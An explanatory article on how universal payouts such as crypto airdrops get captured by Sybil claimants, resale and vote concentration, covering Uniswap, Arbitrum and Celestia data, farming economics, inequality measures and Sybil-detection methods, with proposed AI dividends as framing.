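# How universal payouts get captured, from token airdrops to proposed AI dividends

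## What is a universal payout, and when has it been captured?

A universal payout is meant to give every member of a large group a share, usually an equal one. Governments make these payouts in cash, while crypto projects use airdrops, which are free distributions of digital tokens to accounts that meet set conditions. *The Uniswap Airdrop* (Alsie L., 2022) traces airdrops to 2014, when the Auroracoin project gave coins to the citizens of Iceland. The coin rose to $61 soon after launch but traded at about three cents by late 2022.

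A payout is captured when a few parties end up with much of the value or control that its designers meant to spread. With most payouts, outsiders can't check whether this has happened, but airdrops leave a public record of every transfer, so anyone can trace the tokens. That record has a new use in 2026, as proposals circulate for an AI dividend, which is meant to pass wealth from AI to the whole public through a payment, share or credit.

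### One airdrop from snapshot to vote

Uniswap opened in November 2018 as an exchange for swapping one token for another. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A token is an entry on that ledger, where a program records how many units each address holds. An address is an account that anyone can open without giving a name, and one person can open any number at almost no cost. Some exchanges, such as Binance, are companies that take custody of their customers' tokens. Uniswap is a decentralised exchange, where a program sets the price and settles the trade directly on the ledger.

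On 16 September 2020 Uniswap Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced a token called UNI, with a supply of one billion (*Introducing UNI*, 2020). It used a snapshot of the ledger at the start of 1 September to list every address that had ever used Uniswap. The holder of each address could claim 400 UNI, however little they had traded. The list held 251,534 addresses, about 12,000 of which had made only failed transactions.

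Some addresses got more than the equal grants. The 49,192 addresses that had deposited tokens for others to trade against shared a further 49 million UNI, in proportion to how much they deposited and for how long, with the early days weighted more heavily. Another 220 addresses got 1,000 UNI each because they had owned or redeemed a token exchangeable for a pair of Uniswap socks. The equal grants made up a tenth of the supply. Team members, investors and advisers got 40%, released over four years, and most of the rest went to a treasury controlled by UNI holders.

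The snapshot was taken two weeks before the announcement, so nobody could open extra addresses in response. Someone who already used five addresses, for privacy or convenience, could still collect five grants.

To claim the tokens, the owner of an eligible address had to send a transaction and pay the network's fee. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023), in *Airdrops*, counted 221,087 addresses that had done so by October 2024. The median claim was 400 UNI, the mean 620 and the largest 2.1 million. On the first day, 400 UNI was worth about $1,200. The Defiant's *Uniswap's UNI Instantly Becomes One of DeFi's Most Widely Held Tokens* likened the windfall to a universal basic income for that part of crypto.

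Recipients could keep their UNI or sell it by moving it to an exchange and swapping it for another currency. They sold 43.69% of the claimed tokens this way in their first transfer. Across the nine airdrops in the same study, the most common destination was Uniswap itself.

UNI is also a governance token, which gives holders one vote per token on the project's rules and spending. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert et al., 2025) explains that a holder's tokens carry no active votes until the holder assigns them, either to their own address or to a delegate, someone who votes with tokens that others hold. Under the launch rules, a proposal needed a majority and a quorum of 40 million votes in favour, 4% of all UNI. If it passed, a program carried out the change after a two-day delay. Forty million votes equal 100,000 ordinary grants, so ordinary recipients could pass a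 proposal by themselves only if two in five eligible users claimed their tokens, kept them and voted the same way.

The first proposal to reach a vote would have lowered the quorum to 30 million votes. It came from Dharma, a crypto wallet company, which together with Gauntlet, a financial modelling firm, had 30 million votes, as many as 75,000 ordinary grants carry. According to CoinJournal's *Uniswap's first governance vote has been narrowly defeated*, some users saw an attempt to seize control, because the two firms could then have passed whatever they liked. They might, for example, have passed a further airdrop for Dharma's own customers, whom the snapshot had missed. The proposal won over 95% of the votes, with 272 voters in favour and 48 against, but failed because it did not reach the existing quorum.

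Five years later, the holders voted to spend part of the exchange's trading fees on destroying UNI, which makes the remaining tokens scarcer. The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025) reports more than 125 million votes for and 742 against, fewer than two ordinary grants carry. The margin may reflect agreement more than domination, since nearly every holder stood to gain.

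### Three routes to capture

Capture at the claim happens when one party collects many shares, usually as a Sybil claimant, a person or group posing as many separate claimants. Someone with a thousand addresses on Uniswap's list would have received 400,000 UNI. The ledger may not link those addresses to each other, so 221,087 claims may represent many fewer people.

Capture by resale happens when shares reach many people and then pass to a few buyers. Heavy selling alone does not establish it, because resale can also spread shares more widely than the payout did, so it depends on who ends up holding the shares. Alsie L. counted more than 825,000 wallets that held UNI at some time but never received the airdrop, nearly four times the number of claimants.

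Control is captured when a few people decide for everyone. This often follows from the other routes, since whoever gathers tokens gathers votes, but it can also happen while ownership stays wide, if most holders don't vote or if they assign their votes to the same delegate. In the 52 token-governed organisations with delegate data in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026), the largest delegate has a median of 41.6% of the delegated votes. An issuer can also build in the imbalance from the start. Uniswap Labs reserved 18% of UNI for investors, nearly twice what all the ordinary users could claim in equal grants. Although the value of that reserve was never part of the payout, control arguably was, because the company had promised "shared community ownership".

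A payout can go badly without anyone capturing it. The 12,000 addresses that had only failed transactions could claim 4.8 million UNI, worth over $14 million on the first day. It would be fair to call that waste, but no one collected other people's shares unless a few people owned most of the addresses. The roughly 30,000 grants still unclaimed two years later also missed their target without enriching a few people.

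If a flat grant gives a millionaire and a student 400 tokens each, the millionaire has captured nothing by taking one share. Perhaps the student should have received more because they need it more, but that is an argument against the rule of equal shares.

Capture by resale is harder to separate from a recipient's free choice to sell. Alsie L., who otherwise criticizes the airdrop harshly, grants that "there's nothing wrong with selling" it, since some recipients may need the money and others may doubt the project. A recipient who sold her 400 UNI for $1,200 received her share in dollars. Those tokens would have fetched over $16,000 when UNI later peaked at $41, but the buyers took the risk, and anyone who bought at the peak had lost more than four-fifths of the money by November 2022. If the designers of a payout want to spread purchasing power, a sale at a fair price achieves that, and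 it hardly matters who holds the tokens afterwards.

If a payout is meant to spread ownership or votes, resale can defeat its purpose. Each seller gives up a vote too small to have changed any outcome, so selling is sensible, but together the sales determine who runs the project. The payout has then failed even if every seller is content and every price is fair. Judging whether resale amounts to capture therefore requires knowing what the payout was supposed to spread, and airdrops are often meant to spread both money and votes.

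### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of capture is the largest holders' share. Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, found that 386,029 addresses held UNI in June 2026, and that the top ten held 51.7% of the supply.

The Gini coefficient takes in everybody. It is the average gap between two holders picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. For k holders with holdings x₁ to xₖ:

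G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2k Σᵢ xᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many holders has everything. Liu and colleagues put it at 0.998 for UNI.

Either measure requires a list of holders, but a ledger lists only addresses. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, by Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two people who hold 10 tokens each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. If one of them moves a token to a second address of their own, the ledger reads (10, 9, 1). The gaps between the three addresses are 1, 8 and 9. Counting each gap in both directions gives 36, and dividing by 2 × 3 addresses × 20 tokens gives a Gini coefficient of 0.3, although each person still holds 10 tokens.

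Splitting tokens across addresses can also hide inequality. Suppose one person holds 30 tokens and another holds 10, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the larger holder spreads the 30 tokens over three addresses, the ledger shows four addresses with 10 each and the coefficient drops to 0, though that person still holds three-quarters of the total. The same happens in an equal airdrop when a Sybil claimant collects through many addresses. A thousand addresses with 400 UNI each have a coefficient of 0, whoever owns them.

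Economists ordinarily require an inequality measure to fall when a richer person gives some wealth to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two. Yaish and colleagues prove that no measure with this property can stay unchanged when people split their accounts. In their example, one person who owns everything can divide it between two accounts as (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1). The transfer requirement makes the second split more unequal, but a measure unaffected by splitting would have to score both the same. The only measures unaffected by splitting depend solely on total wealth, so they cannot tell an equal distribution from an unequal one with the same total.

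Getting a true figure therefore requires finding out who owns the addresses, which is slow. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Blockchain Governance*, matched addresses to owners using public labels and voluntary disclosures. For Compound, a lending service whose token works much like UNI, they could identify the owners of only 265 of the 210,598 addresses holding the token. But they could identify the owners of about half of the addresses that had ranked among the ten most powerful voters on any proposal.

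An address can also represent many people, or nobody. In November 2022 Binance was the second-largest holder of the UNI in circulation, but those tokens belonged to its customers. The two largest addresses in Liu and colleagues' data are the project's treasury and the burn address, where people send tokens to destroy them. The burn address holds 10.8% of the supply. Much of the 51.7% therefore belongs to no one who could sell it or vote with it.

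The choice of which addresses to count has its clearest effect on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which regulators use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a single owner scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated and those below 1,000 as unconcentrated. Liu and colleagues computed the index for UNI under several defensible rules about which addresses to include, and got results from 109 to 2,336. The Gini coefficient moved by less than 0.003 across the same rules. Because the list includes hundreds of thousands of tiny holdings, the coefficient stays near 1 almost regardless of how the largest holdings are distributed, so it is poor at detecting capture by a few.

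Even the number of UNI holders is uncertain. For November 2022, Messias, Pahari and their co-authors report 358,238 accounts with UNI, while Alsie L. reports a little over 230,000 wallets, perhaps because they treated tiny leftover balances differently. Both figures exceed the number of addresses that claimed the airdrop, so the count alone would suggest that ownership had widened.

The smallest number of holders who could carry a decision together is a better measure of how concentrated voting power is. The count is misleading if it includes addresses that cannot vote, such as Uniswap's treasury program, which alone holds enough UNI to reach quorum.

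Whether a few parties captured a payout depends on who holds the value and the votes at the claim, after resale and when decisions are made. At the claim, the relevant measure is the number of shares per person, as far as addresses can be grouped by owner. After resale, it is the holdings of the largest real owners, excluding treasury and burn addresses and counting exchange balances separately. For decisions, it is the votes people actually cast and how few of them would have been enough. The results can differ greatly between these stages. Uniswap's largest claimant took only 1.54% of the tokens handed out, but by June 2026 two addresses able to vote together held enough UNI to reach the quorum. Liu and colleagues think effective control is even narrower because many holders never assign their votes.

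## Why do equal payouts attract fake claimants?

An equal payout gives the same amount to every accepted claim, so a second accepted claim doubles a person's share. Whether this is worth doing depends on the cost of a second identity, which is what a person must spend to get one more claim accepted. Opening another address is almost free, but many airdrops also require past activity at each address, which takes time, fees and some money to move around. An issuer can raise the cost further by checking that each claimant is a different human, though a claimant can still pay somebody else to pass the check. The essay *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* estimates that an extra identity obtained this way costs about $20 to $100.

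In crypto, "farmers" are people who perform an airdrop's qualifying actions only to collect the payout, whether they use one address or many. A short model shows how many fake claims farmers will make.

### Claims multiply until they stop paying

Suppose an issuer divides a pool of R dollars equally among N claims. H of the claims come from real people, who each claim once at no cost. The rest come from farmers, who pay c for each fake claim. One more fake claim earns about R/N, so it is profitable as long as R/N is greater than c. Under free entry, meaning that anyone can become a farmer, new claims keep arriving until

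R/N = c

The number of claims is then R/c. Each real person receives c dollars, so real people as a group keep this fraction of the pool:

H·c/R

Suppose a $100 million pool is split equally, and 100,000 real people would get $1,000 each if nobody cheated. If a fake identity costs $20, cheaters add claims until each one pays only $20. That happens at 5 million claims, 4.9 million of them fake, and real people get $2 million, or 2% of the pool. If a fake identity costs $500, cheaters stop at 200,000 total claims and real people get 50%.

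Farmers as a group make no profit in either case. When an identity costs $20, they collect $98 million and spend all of it on making the claims. The money ends up with whoever supplies the identities, such as network operators who charge transaction fees or people who rent out their faces. An equal payout can therefore miss nearly all of its intended recipients.

The first fake claim earns just under R/H, the amount an honest person would receive. Nobody has a reason to make it if

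c ≥ R/H

In the example, a second identity has to cost at least $1,000 to make a fake claim unprofitable. This minimum depends on the payment per person, not on the size of the pool. Paying $5 each to a billion people is safe if a second identity costs $5, but paying $10,000 each to the residents of a small town is safe only if a second identity costs $10,000.

*Platform Building with Fake Users* (Halaburda, Livshits and Yaish, 2024) finds a similar threshold in a fuller model, where a real user's first claim costs less than a farmer's claim. A small pool then attracts only real users, and farmers enter once it grows past a certain size. The paper also models the opposite case, where farmers with automated tools can claim more cheaply than real users. Competition then pushes the payment down to the farmers' cost, which is too little to make claiming worthwhile for real users, so they stop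 claiming and get nothing.

### One farmer instead of many

Under free entry, a newcomer ignores the fact that each extra claim shrinks everyone else's payment. A farmer who controlled every fake claim would not ignore it, because the shrinking payments would be their own. With F fake claims, this farmer's profit is F·R/(H + F) − c·F. It peaks when the income from one more claim, after subtracting the loss on the others, equals c. That gives a total number of claims, real and fake, of

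N = √(R·H/c)

With the $20 identity, this comes to about 707,000 claims paying $141 each. Real people keep 14% of the pool. The farmer spends $12 million and profits by about $74 million. Real people get seven times as much as under free entry, but this is the plainer case of capture because one party ends up with most of the money.

Real people's share is now the square root of what it was under free entry, and it still reaches 100% when c equals R/H. An issuer who meets the safe condition therefore doesn't need to know how many farmers there are.

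| Cost of a second identity | Real people's share under free entry | Real people's share with a single farmer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2% | 14% |
| $100 | 10% | 32% |
| $500 | 50% | 71% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 100% |

A single farmer's restraint quickly disappears with competition. At $20 per identity, two equally skilled farmers, each choosing the most profitable number of claims given the other's, would bring total claims to 2.6 million and leave real people with less than 4% of the money.

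### Fixed grants and fixed pools

In this model, only dilution stops entry. If the issuer promises a fixed amount per claim, a new claim doesn't reduce the others. Halaburda and colleagues prove that farmers stay out if the amount is below their cost and make unlimited claims if it is above. Misjudging that cost by a dollar can therefore leave an issuer with an unlimited bill instead of no fake claims. A fixed total caps the issuer's loss, but fake claims then shrink real claimants' shares.

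Companies outside crypto have had the same problem with sign-up and referral bonuses. Halaburda and colleagues cite a DoorDash participant who earned $194,800 in referral rewards through 487 accounts, or $400 per account. PayPal disclosed that it believed people had illegitimately created 4.5 million accounts as it expanded its use of such incentives.

Combining a fixed payment with a shared pool can be worse than using a pool alone. If each claim earns a fixed amount r plus a share of a pool Ω, and another identity costs c, people keep adding claims until the number reaches Ω/(c − r). Suppose an issuer with a $100 million pool guarantees every claimant another $15, and a second identity costs $20. The number of claims rises from 5 million to 20 million, and the issuer pays $400 million instead of $100 million.

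The cost of Uniswap's fixed grant was limited only because the snapshot came before the announcement. That is hard to repeat, because users who have seen one retroactive airdrop can build up histories at many addresses in the hope of another.

Halaburda and colleagues argue that farming isn't always wasteful. If the rewarded action is useful in itself, such as depositing tokens that others can trade against, farmers may supply it more cheaply than ordinary users would, which benefits everyone on the platform. Screening out every farmer could then leave real users worse off. But the argument doesn't cover rewards for merely signing up. It also hardly applies to a universal payout, which pays people for belonging to a group, because a fake member contributes nothing to the group.

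### Why a yearly payout is harder to protect

An identity that lasts can collect every later payment too. A farmer will therefore pay up to its present value, which is the sum of all future payments, with later ones counting for less. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* writes this as

V = Σₜ Eₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

where Eₜ is what the identity earns in year t and r is now the yearly discount rate. For $1,000 paid today and every year afterwards, at a rate of 5%, V is $21,000. A payout of $100 million a year to the same 100,000 people is thus safe only if a lasting identity costs $21,000, compared with $1,000 for a single payout.

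Expecting yearly payments has just as large an effect on an unsafe payout. When an identity cost $500, real people got half of the single pool. If farmers expect the payments to continue every year, they keep entering until each claim pays about $24 a year. At that point there are 4.2 million claims, and real people get 2.4% of the money.

The issuer can reduce how much a fake identity must cost to deter farmers by making identities expire. If every claimant has to pass the check again each year, a farmer pays the cost of a fake, c, every year, and the safe level returns to $1,000. Removing a fifth of the surviving fakes each year also helps. It cuts the value of a fake from $21,000 to $4,200, which is still more than four times the safe level for a single payout.

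According to the essay, a further problem arises when several payouts rely on the same identity check. Each new payout makes a fake identity more valuable but no more expensive to obtain. If a fake identity costs $1,000, someone who uses it to claim one $600 payout loses money, but someone who uses it to claim two collects $1,200 and makes a profit. Neither issuer controls what the other offers, so either can weaken the protection that both depend on.

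### Small users or split accounts

An issuer that can't tell people apart can still see what each address has done, so many airdrops pay by activity. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum at lower cost, set aside 1.16 billion tokens for its users in March 2023. The Arbitrum Foundation's *$ARB airdrop eligibility and distribution specifications* list the milestones that earned an address points, such as making more than 4, 10, 25 and 100 transactions. Each qualifying address got between 625 and 10,250 tokens.

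The narrow range of grants was good for small users, but it also gave people a reason to open many small accounts. Twenty addresses receiving the minimum got 12,500 tokens in total, more than the maximum for a single address. At the launch-day price of about $1.38, those tokens were worth about $17,250.

Arbitrum's minimum payout, 625 tokens, required three points. A user could earn them with one address by moving funds onto the network and making five transactions spread over two months. Someone who made 101 small transactions from one address over two months, after the network's August 2022 upgrade, would have scored six points and received 1,625 tokens. The same person could have made five transactions from each of twenty addresses and collected 12,500. Arbitrum took away a point if an address had made all its transactions within 48 hours, or if it held very little ether, Ethereum's currency,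 and had used no more than one program. A patient claimant could avoid both deductions cheaply.

Better thresholds would not have removed the problem. Let f(x) be the payment to an address with activity x. A rule favours small users if it pays them more per unit of activity, so that f(x)/x falls as x rises. Now suppose that a user with activity x + y splits it between two addresses. Each address is smaller than the original, so each earns more per unit, and therefore

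f(x) + f(y) > f(x + y)

When every address receives an equal payout, a person can collect more by splitting their activity across several addresses. To prevent this, a formula must never pay two addresses more than it would pay one address with their combined activity. No formula can do this and still pay each person equally if its only input is what each address did, because a student's only address may look exactly like an airdrop farmer's twentieth.

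Charging a fee for each address reduces the gain from using many addresses but doesn't remove it. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves this for voting rules based on token balances. One such rule, quadratic voting, gives an address votes equal to the square root of its tokens, so 10,000 tokens in one address carry 100 votes. If each extra address costs one token, the holder gets the most votes by putting one token in each of 5,000 addresses and spending the other 5,000 on fees, which yields 5,000 votes.

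Higher fees or minimum balances change how many votes each token gives, but large holders who split their tokens across addresses still gain votes at least in proportion to their tokens. The square-root rule's reduction in voting power, meant for the rich, applies only to honest holders, who keep their tokens at one address. Bennett and colleagues estimate that a splitter could carry a $300 million Uniswap vote under this rule for about $75,000. An honest holder with the same budget would have less than 0.4% of the votes needed.

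The same arithmetic applies to a payout that depends on balances or activity. A fee that rose with each additional address could stop claimants from splitting across addresses, but the issuer would need to know which addresses had the same owner, and could then pay each person once instead.

The remaining option is to pay in proportion to activity. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) study how to divide a reward among Bitcoin miners, who contribute computing power to the network and can pose as any number of separate miners. They prove that the proportional rule is the only one that pays out the whole reward, ignores miners' names and gives miners nothing to gain by splitting into several identities or merging. Their proof assumes that miners care only about their average reward, not risk.

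A square-root rule also rewards miners for splitting their computing power across accounts. Two miners who each have 16 units of computing power get half the reward each. If one of them splits into four accounts with 4 units each, the square roots of those accounts' units add up to 8, compared with 4 for the other miner, so the splitter gets two-thirds of the reward.

Paying people in proportion to the money they move through a network removes the gain from splitting it across accounts, but someone who moves $250,000 gets 250 times as much as someone who moves $1,000. Uniswap's extra grants to depositors roughly followed this principle. It is a reasonable way to reward contributions, but people who haven't used the network get nothing.

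### Where real farmers depart from the model

The free-entry model predicts that farmers will add fake claims until the payment falls to their own cost. Payments in Arbitrum's airdrop stayed well above that level. Messias and colleagues found that 583,137 addresses received an average of 1,874 tokens, worth about $2,600 at the launch-day price. Even the minimum payment was worth over $860, probably far more than the fees for five transactions. Many more fake claims could have been profitable, although fake claimants took a substantial share of several airdrops.

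One likely reason is that farmers had to pay their costs before the snapshot, when they didn't yet know the rules or the token's price. The model can account for this by using the pool's expected value instead of its actual value. If farmers think there is only an even chance of an airdrop, the $20 identity attracts 2.5 million claims instead of 5 million, and real people keep 4% of the pool instead of 2%. Uniswap's airdrop was a surprise, which would have reduced entry much further. A public payout has no such protection if a legislature sets the amount and the rules in public.

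Farmers can lose money on an airdrop even if nobody catches them. In *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied Hop, a service for moving tokens between Ethereum and the cheaper networks built on it. Hop disqualified farmers whom other users had reported before its 2022 airdrop. For 150 reported groups with 3,551 addresses, the researchers calculated what each group would have earned if nobody had caught it, valuing the tokens at the launch price and subtracting the fees the group had paid. They found that 104 groups would have made a profit and 46 would have lost money.

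Some claimants may have lost money because they guessed the rules wrong. Hop's formula gave no extra credit for moving more than $3,000 through an address, yet one reported address had moved over $85,000. The calculation leaves out the cost of labour and software, so it probably overstates the profits. The sample also includes only groups that other users noticed, which may have been clumsier than most.

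Airdrop farmers respond to expected rewards. Among the Hop groups, chains of transfers surged in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was reporting rumours of airdrops. These chains passed nearly the same sum from one address to another within half an hour, and in about half of the groups, most addresses took part in them. A farmer needs less money for a second identity this way, because the same money can build a history for many addresses.

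Free entry is also only an approximation, because some people farm more cheaply than others. The cheapest farmers enter first, and the payment settles at the cost of the last one to enter, so the others make a profit. But costs may not rise quickly with scale. Messias and colleagues describe a single farmer who used over 20,000 accounts to qualify for an airdrop by ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum.

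Detecting fake claims has a more predictable effect. If the issuer catches a fraction d of fake claims and pays them nothing, a farmer has to make an average of 1/(1 − d) claims to get one accepted, so the effective cost of a second identity rises from c to c/(1 − d). Catching nine out of ten fakes turns the $20 identity into a $200 one and raises real people's share from 2% to 20%, but farmers still take the other 80% by submitting more claims. Reaching the safe level of $1,000 would require catching 98% of fakes without rejecting real people by mistake.

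Luo and colleagues also model an offer that lets farmers keep part of their reward if they confess. A farmer should accept if the share they would keep is at least as large as their chance of not getting caught. LayerZero, a service that passes messages between blockchains, offered 15% in 2024, so confessing made sense only for farmers who put their chance of getting caught at 85% or more. In the model, each confession makes the remaining farmers easier to catch, so a threat that leads some farmers to confess can lead others to do the same.

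## How much of the airdrops did fake claimants take?

The two best-documented estimates are that Sybil claimants took about 22% of the tokens in Arbitrum's 2023 airdrop and 27% in the 2023 airdrop by Celestia, a network that stores data for other blockchains. The ledger doesn't record who owns an address, so each figure depends on an investigator's judgement about which addresses have the same owner. Using a different threshold can change the result by ten percentage points or more.

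### How investigators link addresses

A new address can't do anything until it holds some of the network's currency to pay fees, so its owner has to send it money first. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) describes two patterns that farmers leave when they fund many addresses. In a radial pattern, one address funds all the others. In a sequential pattern, the farmer funds the first address, performs the qualifying actions there and sends the remaining money to the next.

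Some farmers use Disperse, a tool that splits a sum among many addresses in one transaction, which puts all the addresses on the same public record. A researcher at Nansen, the analytics firm that helped design Arbitrum's airdrop, told The Block that hundreds of wallets funded this way would make three to five transactions each, often just trading the same digital collectibles among themselves.

Investigators also look at where the money goes afterwards. A company-run exchange usually gives each customer a separate deposit address, so when fifty addresses send their tokens to one deposit address, a single customer has probably received them all. The Arbitrum Foundation's published *sybil detection* method links each address to the sender of the first ether it received and to the recipient of the last ether it sent.

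Another clue is a repeated sequence of actions. Farmers usually run their addresses with a script, so the addresses do similar things in a similar order. Liu and Zhu turn each address's history into a set of ordered pairs of actions and compare two addresses A and B like this:

similarity(A, B) = pairs found in both / pairs found in either

Suppose address A sends tokens, converts them and then stakes them (locks them up for a reward). That history has three pairs: send–convert, send–stake and convert–stake. At address B, the farmer's script adds a random deposit after the first step, which gives six pairs, including the same three. The addresses share three of six pairs, so their similarity is 0.5. The random step lowers the score but doesn't hide the common order. Liu and Zhu then look for funding patterns among addresses with similar histories, and treat similar histories without such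 a pattern as weak evidence.

Timing can also help identify fake claimants. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained a program on features such as the gap between an address's first funding and its first qualifying action. Farmers tend to create an address shortly before an airdrop and use it immediately, while ordinary users leave longer and less regular gaps. The program also examines addresses up to two transfers away in either direction.

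### Why nobody can check the estimates

Nobody has a list of the true owners to check the results against, and each clue can implicate innocent people. Thousands of strangers withdraw money from the same exchange, so they have the same funding source. People who follow the same online tutorial perform the same actions in the same order.

A group of stolen wallets can also look like a Sybil farm. Shortly before Arbitrum's airdrop, one address sent small amounts of ether to 1,660 previously unconnected wallets. DL News' *Hacker poised to pocket 2.8 million tokens in 'compromised' Arbitrum airdrop* cites an adviser at the risk-assessment group LlamaRisk, who said that many of the wallets were stolen and that the thief was sending them money for the claim fees. This was capture, since one party was about to take 2.8 million tokens, but the wallets' histories came from real users. Excluding the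 wallets as Sybils would have stopped the thief, but it would also have ended any chance of the victims recovering their grants.

Farmers who take more care escape detection. Jupiter, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, found that the largest farmer in its airdrop had claimed through 10,613 wallets. According to Jupiter's *Initial Report For The 10.6K Botnet*, the wallets made their first trades on different days and at different hours, starting as early as May 2023. They also traded different tokens and made different numbers of trades, although each trade was worth less than a cent.

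Wrong accusations push an estimate up and missed farms push it down. Let p be the true share of fake addresses, s the fraction of fakes that a method catches and f the fraction of real addresses that it wrongly flags. The share of addresses it flags is then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

so the true share is

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Before the airdrop on Linea, another network built on Ethereum, Nansen checked 1,297,203 addresses and at first flagged 50.45% of them. Polk explains in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* that the firm assumed most users have several wallets for ordinary reasons, so it raised the thresholds to catch mainly automated groups, typically with about 20 connected wallets. That cut the flagged share to 39.85%, or 516,960 addresses. Nansen stopped flagging 137,483 addresses without any new evidence about who owned them.

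Nansen keeps its method private and gives no error rates, so the rates in these two examples are invented. If that stricter method caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real addresses, the true share of fakes was 66%. If it caught 95% of fakes but wrongly flagged 20% of real addresses, the true share was 26%. Nansen did try to avoid wrong accusations, even if that meant missing some farms, so the true share may well exceed 39.85%, at least if small farmers count. ForkLog's *Linea Eliminates Over Half a Million Sybil Addresses Ahead of Airdrop* reports that Linea excluded the flagged addresses, so the 39.85% measures attempted capture. The amount farmers actually took depends on how many got past the check.

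The closest thing to a list of confirmed fakes comes from Binance, which took back rewards from suspected Sybil claimants who held its BAB token and let them appeal. Liu, Huang and colleagues treat 23,240 of 193,701 addresses as confirmed fakes because their owners either didn't appeal or lost their appeals. Their program scores above 0.9 against these labels on every measure they report. But a real user who missed the notice, or thought the reward too small to appeal over, would also be labeled fake. The high scores therefore show that the program reproduces Binance's decisions, which may be wrong.

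A claim that "80% were bots" is not usable evidence on its own, because the 80% could be a share of addresses or of tokens, counted before or after filtering, and "bots" could mean anyone with two wallets or only farms with hundreds of wallets.

### What Arbitrum's filter missed

About 2.3 million wallets had moved funds onto Arbitrum by the snapshot. Nansen's *An on chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community* counts 625,143 eligible addresses, after the project had removed about 135,000 as Sybils. The Arbitrum Foundation's account is slightly different. It says it merged the accounts in each cluster into one recipient. If so, a farmer it caught may still have kept one grant.

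The filter mainly targeted groups of more than 20 addresses. It ignored links through exchanges, smart contracts and bridges (services that move tokens between networks). This protected strangers who used the same exchange, but it also gave farmers an easy way to hide.

The day before claims opened, *Advanced Analysis For Arbitrum Airdrop* (2023), by the blockchain analytics firm X-explore and the crypto news outlet WuBlockchain, estimated the number of fake claimants. It first used an algorithm that searches a network of transfers for groups of unusually closely connected addresses. The algorithm sorted 279,328 of the 624,136 addresses with ordinary owners into more than 60,000 groups, which could claim 557 million tokens, 47.96% of the total.

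That is a poor measure of farming because the average group had fewer than five addresses, as one would expect if people kept several wallets or friends often sent each other money. Even if every group had a single owner, about 405,000 people would have shared the airdrop.

X-explore and WuBlockchain then kept only the large groups, plus addresses they had identified with high confidence as Sybils on Ethereum and related networks. This left 148,595 addresses with about 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the total. Those tokens were worth about $350 million at the launch-day price.

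Some cases are hard to explain innocently. On 3 and 4 June 2022, 1,001 addresses that later qualified each withdrew between 0.0022 and 0.0023 ether, about $4, from the exchange FTX. Together they could claim 1.04 million tokens. Another 1,274 addresses received identical sums from one address through Disperse. A group of 202 addresses varied the amounts and times of their transactions on Arbitrum but had left identical records on Optimism, a rival network. Another 198 waited to pool their funds until after the snapshot, when doing so could no longer disqualify them.

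The clusters that X-explore and WuBlockchain describe, together with all the large groups that used Disperse, account for at most 18 million of the 253 million tokens, or 7%. X-explore and WuBlockchain offered their full list to Arbitrum but didn't publish an error rate. One of their figures is also slightly off, since they credit 2,997 addresses with 1.83 million tokens, but the minimum grant of 625 tokens would have given that many addresses at least 1.87 million.

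A narrower test is based on where recipients sent their tokens. Within seven days of claiming, 23,068 addresses sent a total of 34.2 million tokens, about 3% of the airdrop, to 86 collecting addresses, each of which received at least 100 such transfers. This misses farms with fewer than 100 addresses and farmers who sold directly from each address, so the true share is probably well above 3%. The 21.8% estimate is plausible but misleadingly precise.

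### Celestia's farms after the claim

Celestia launched its token on 31 October 2023, and within about a day 138,981 of the 191,391 eligible addresses had claimed 44.4 million tokens. X-explore and WuBlockchain's *Exploring the Sybil Group in the Celestia Airdrop After claiming* (2023) followed each address's tokens until they stopped moving or reached an exchange customer's deposit account. It counted addresses whose tokens ended up in the same place as one group.

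Groups of more than 20 addresses made up 20.1% of the addresses, and groups of 5 to 20 made up another 20.7%. But they held much less than 40.8% of the tokens:

| Type of group | Addresses | Tokens received | Average per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 addresses | 27,090 | 5.22 million | 193 |
| 5 to 20 addresses | 27,907 | 6.65 million | 238 |
| No group | 51,494 | 17.05 million | 331 |

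The two kinds of group together received 11.87 million tokens, or 26.7% of those claimed. The remaining fifth or so of the addresses were presumably in groups of two to four, and each group could be one person's wallets.

ForkLog's *Experts* reported that "40% of Celestia tokens went to airdrop hunters", mistaking a share of addresses for a share of tokens. It also called the ungrouped addresses hunters, although X-explore and WuBlockchain had used them as the comparison group of regular users.

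The largest farms were obvious. One received 258 tokens at each of 300 addresses and sent them all to one account on the exchange OKX. Another emptied 106 addresses into one during Celestia's fourth and fifth blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. Of the 149 transfers in the fourth block, 101 came from this farm. Major exchanges did not accept Celestia deposits until about 95 blocks later, so the owner had evidently prepared a script.

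Tracing tokens after the claim can find groups that an earlier filter missed, because it reveals farmers who kept their addresses separate until then. But a farmer with several exchange accounts would show up as several smaller groups, and one who held on to the tokens would not show up at all. Someone who bought tokens privately from 20 recipients would also wrongly appear to own all 20 addresses.

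The estimate also depends on how each exchange works. On Celestia, Binance customers shared one deposit address, and a number attached to each transfer identified the customer. X-explore and WuBlockchain used that number to separate the groups. Otherwise, they would have merged several farms, and possibly thousands of ordinary customers, into one claimant.

### Farms with no known share

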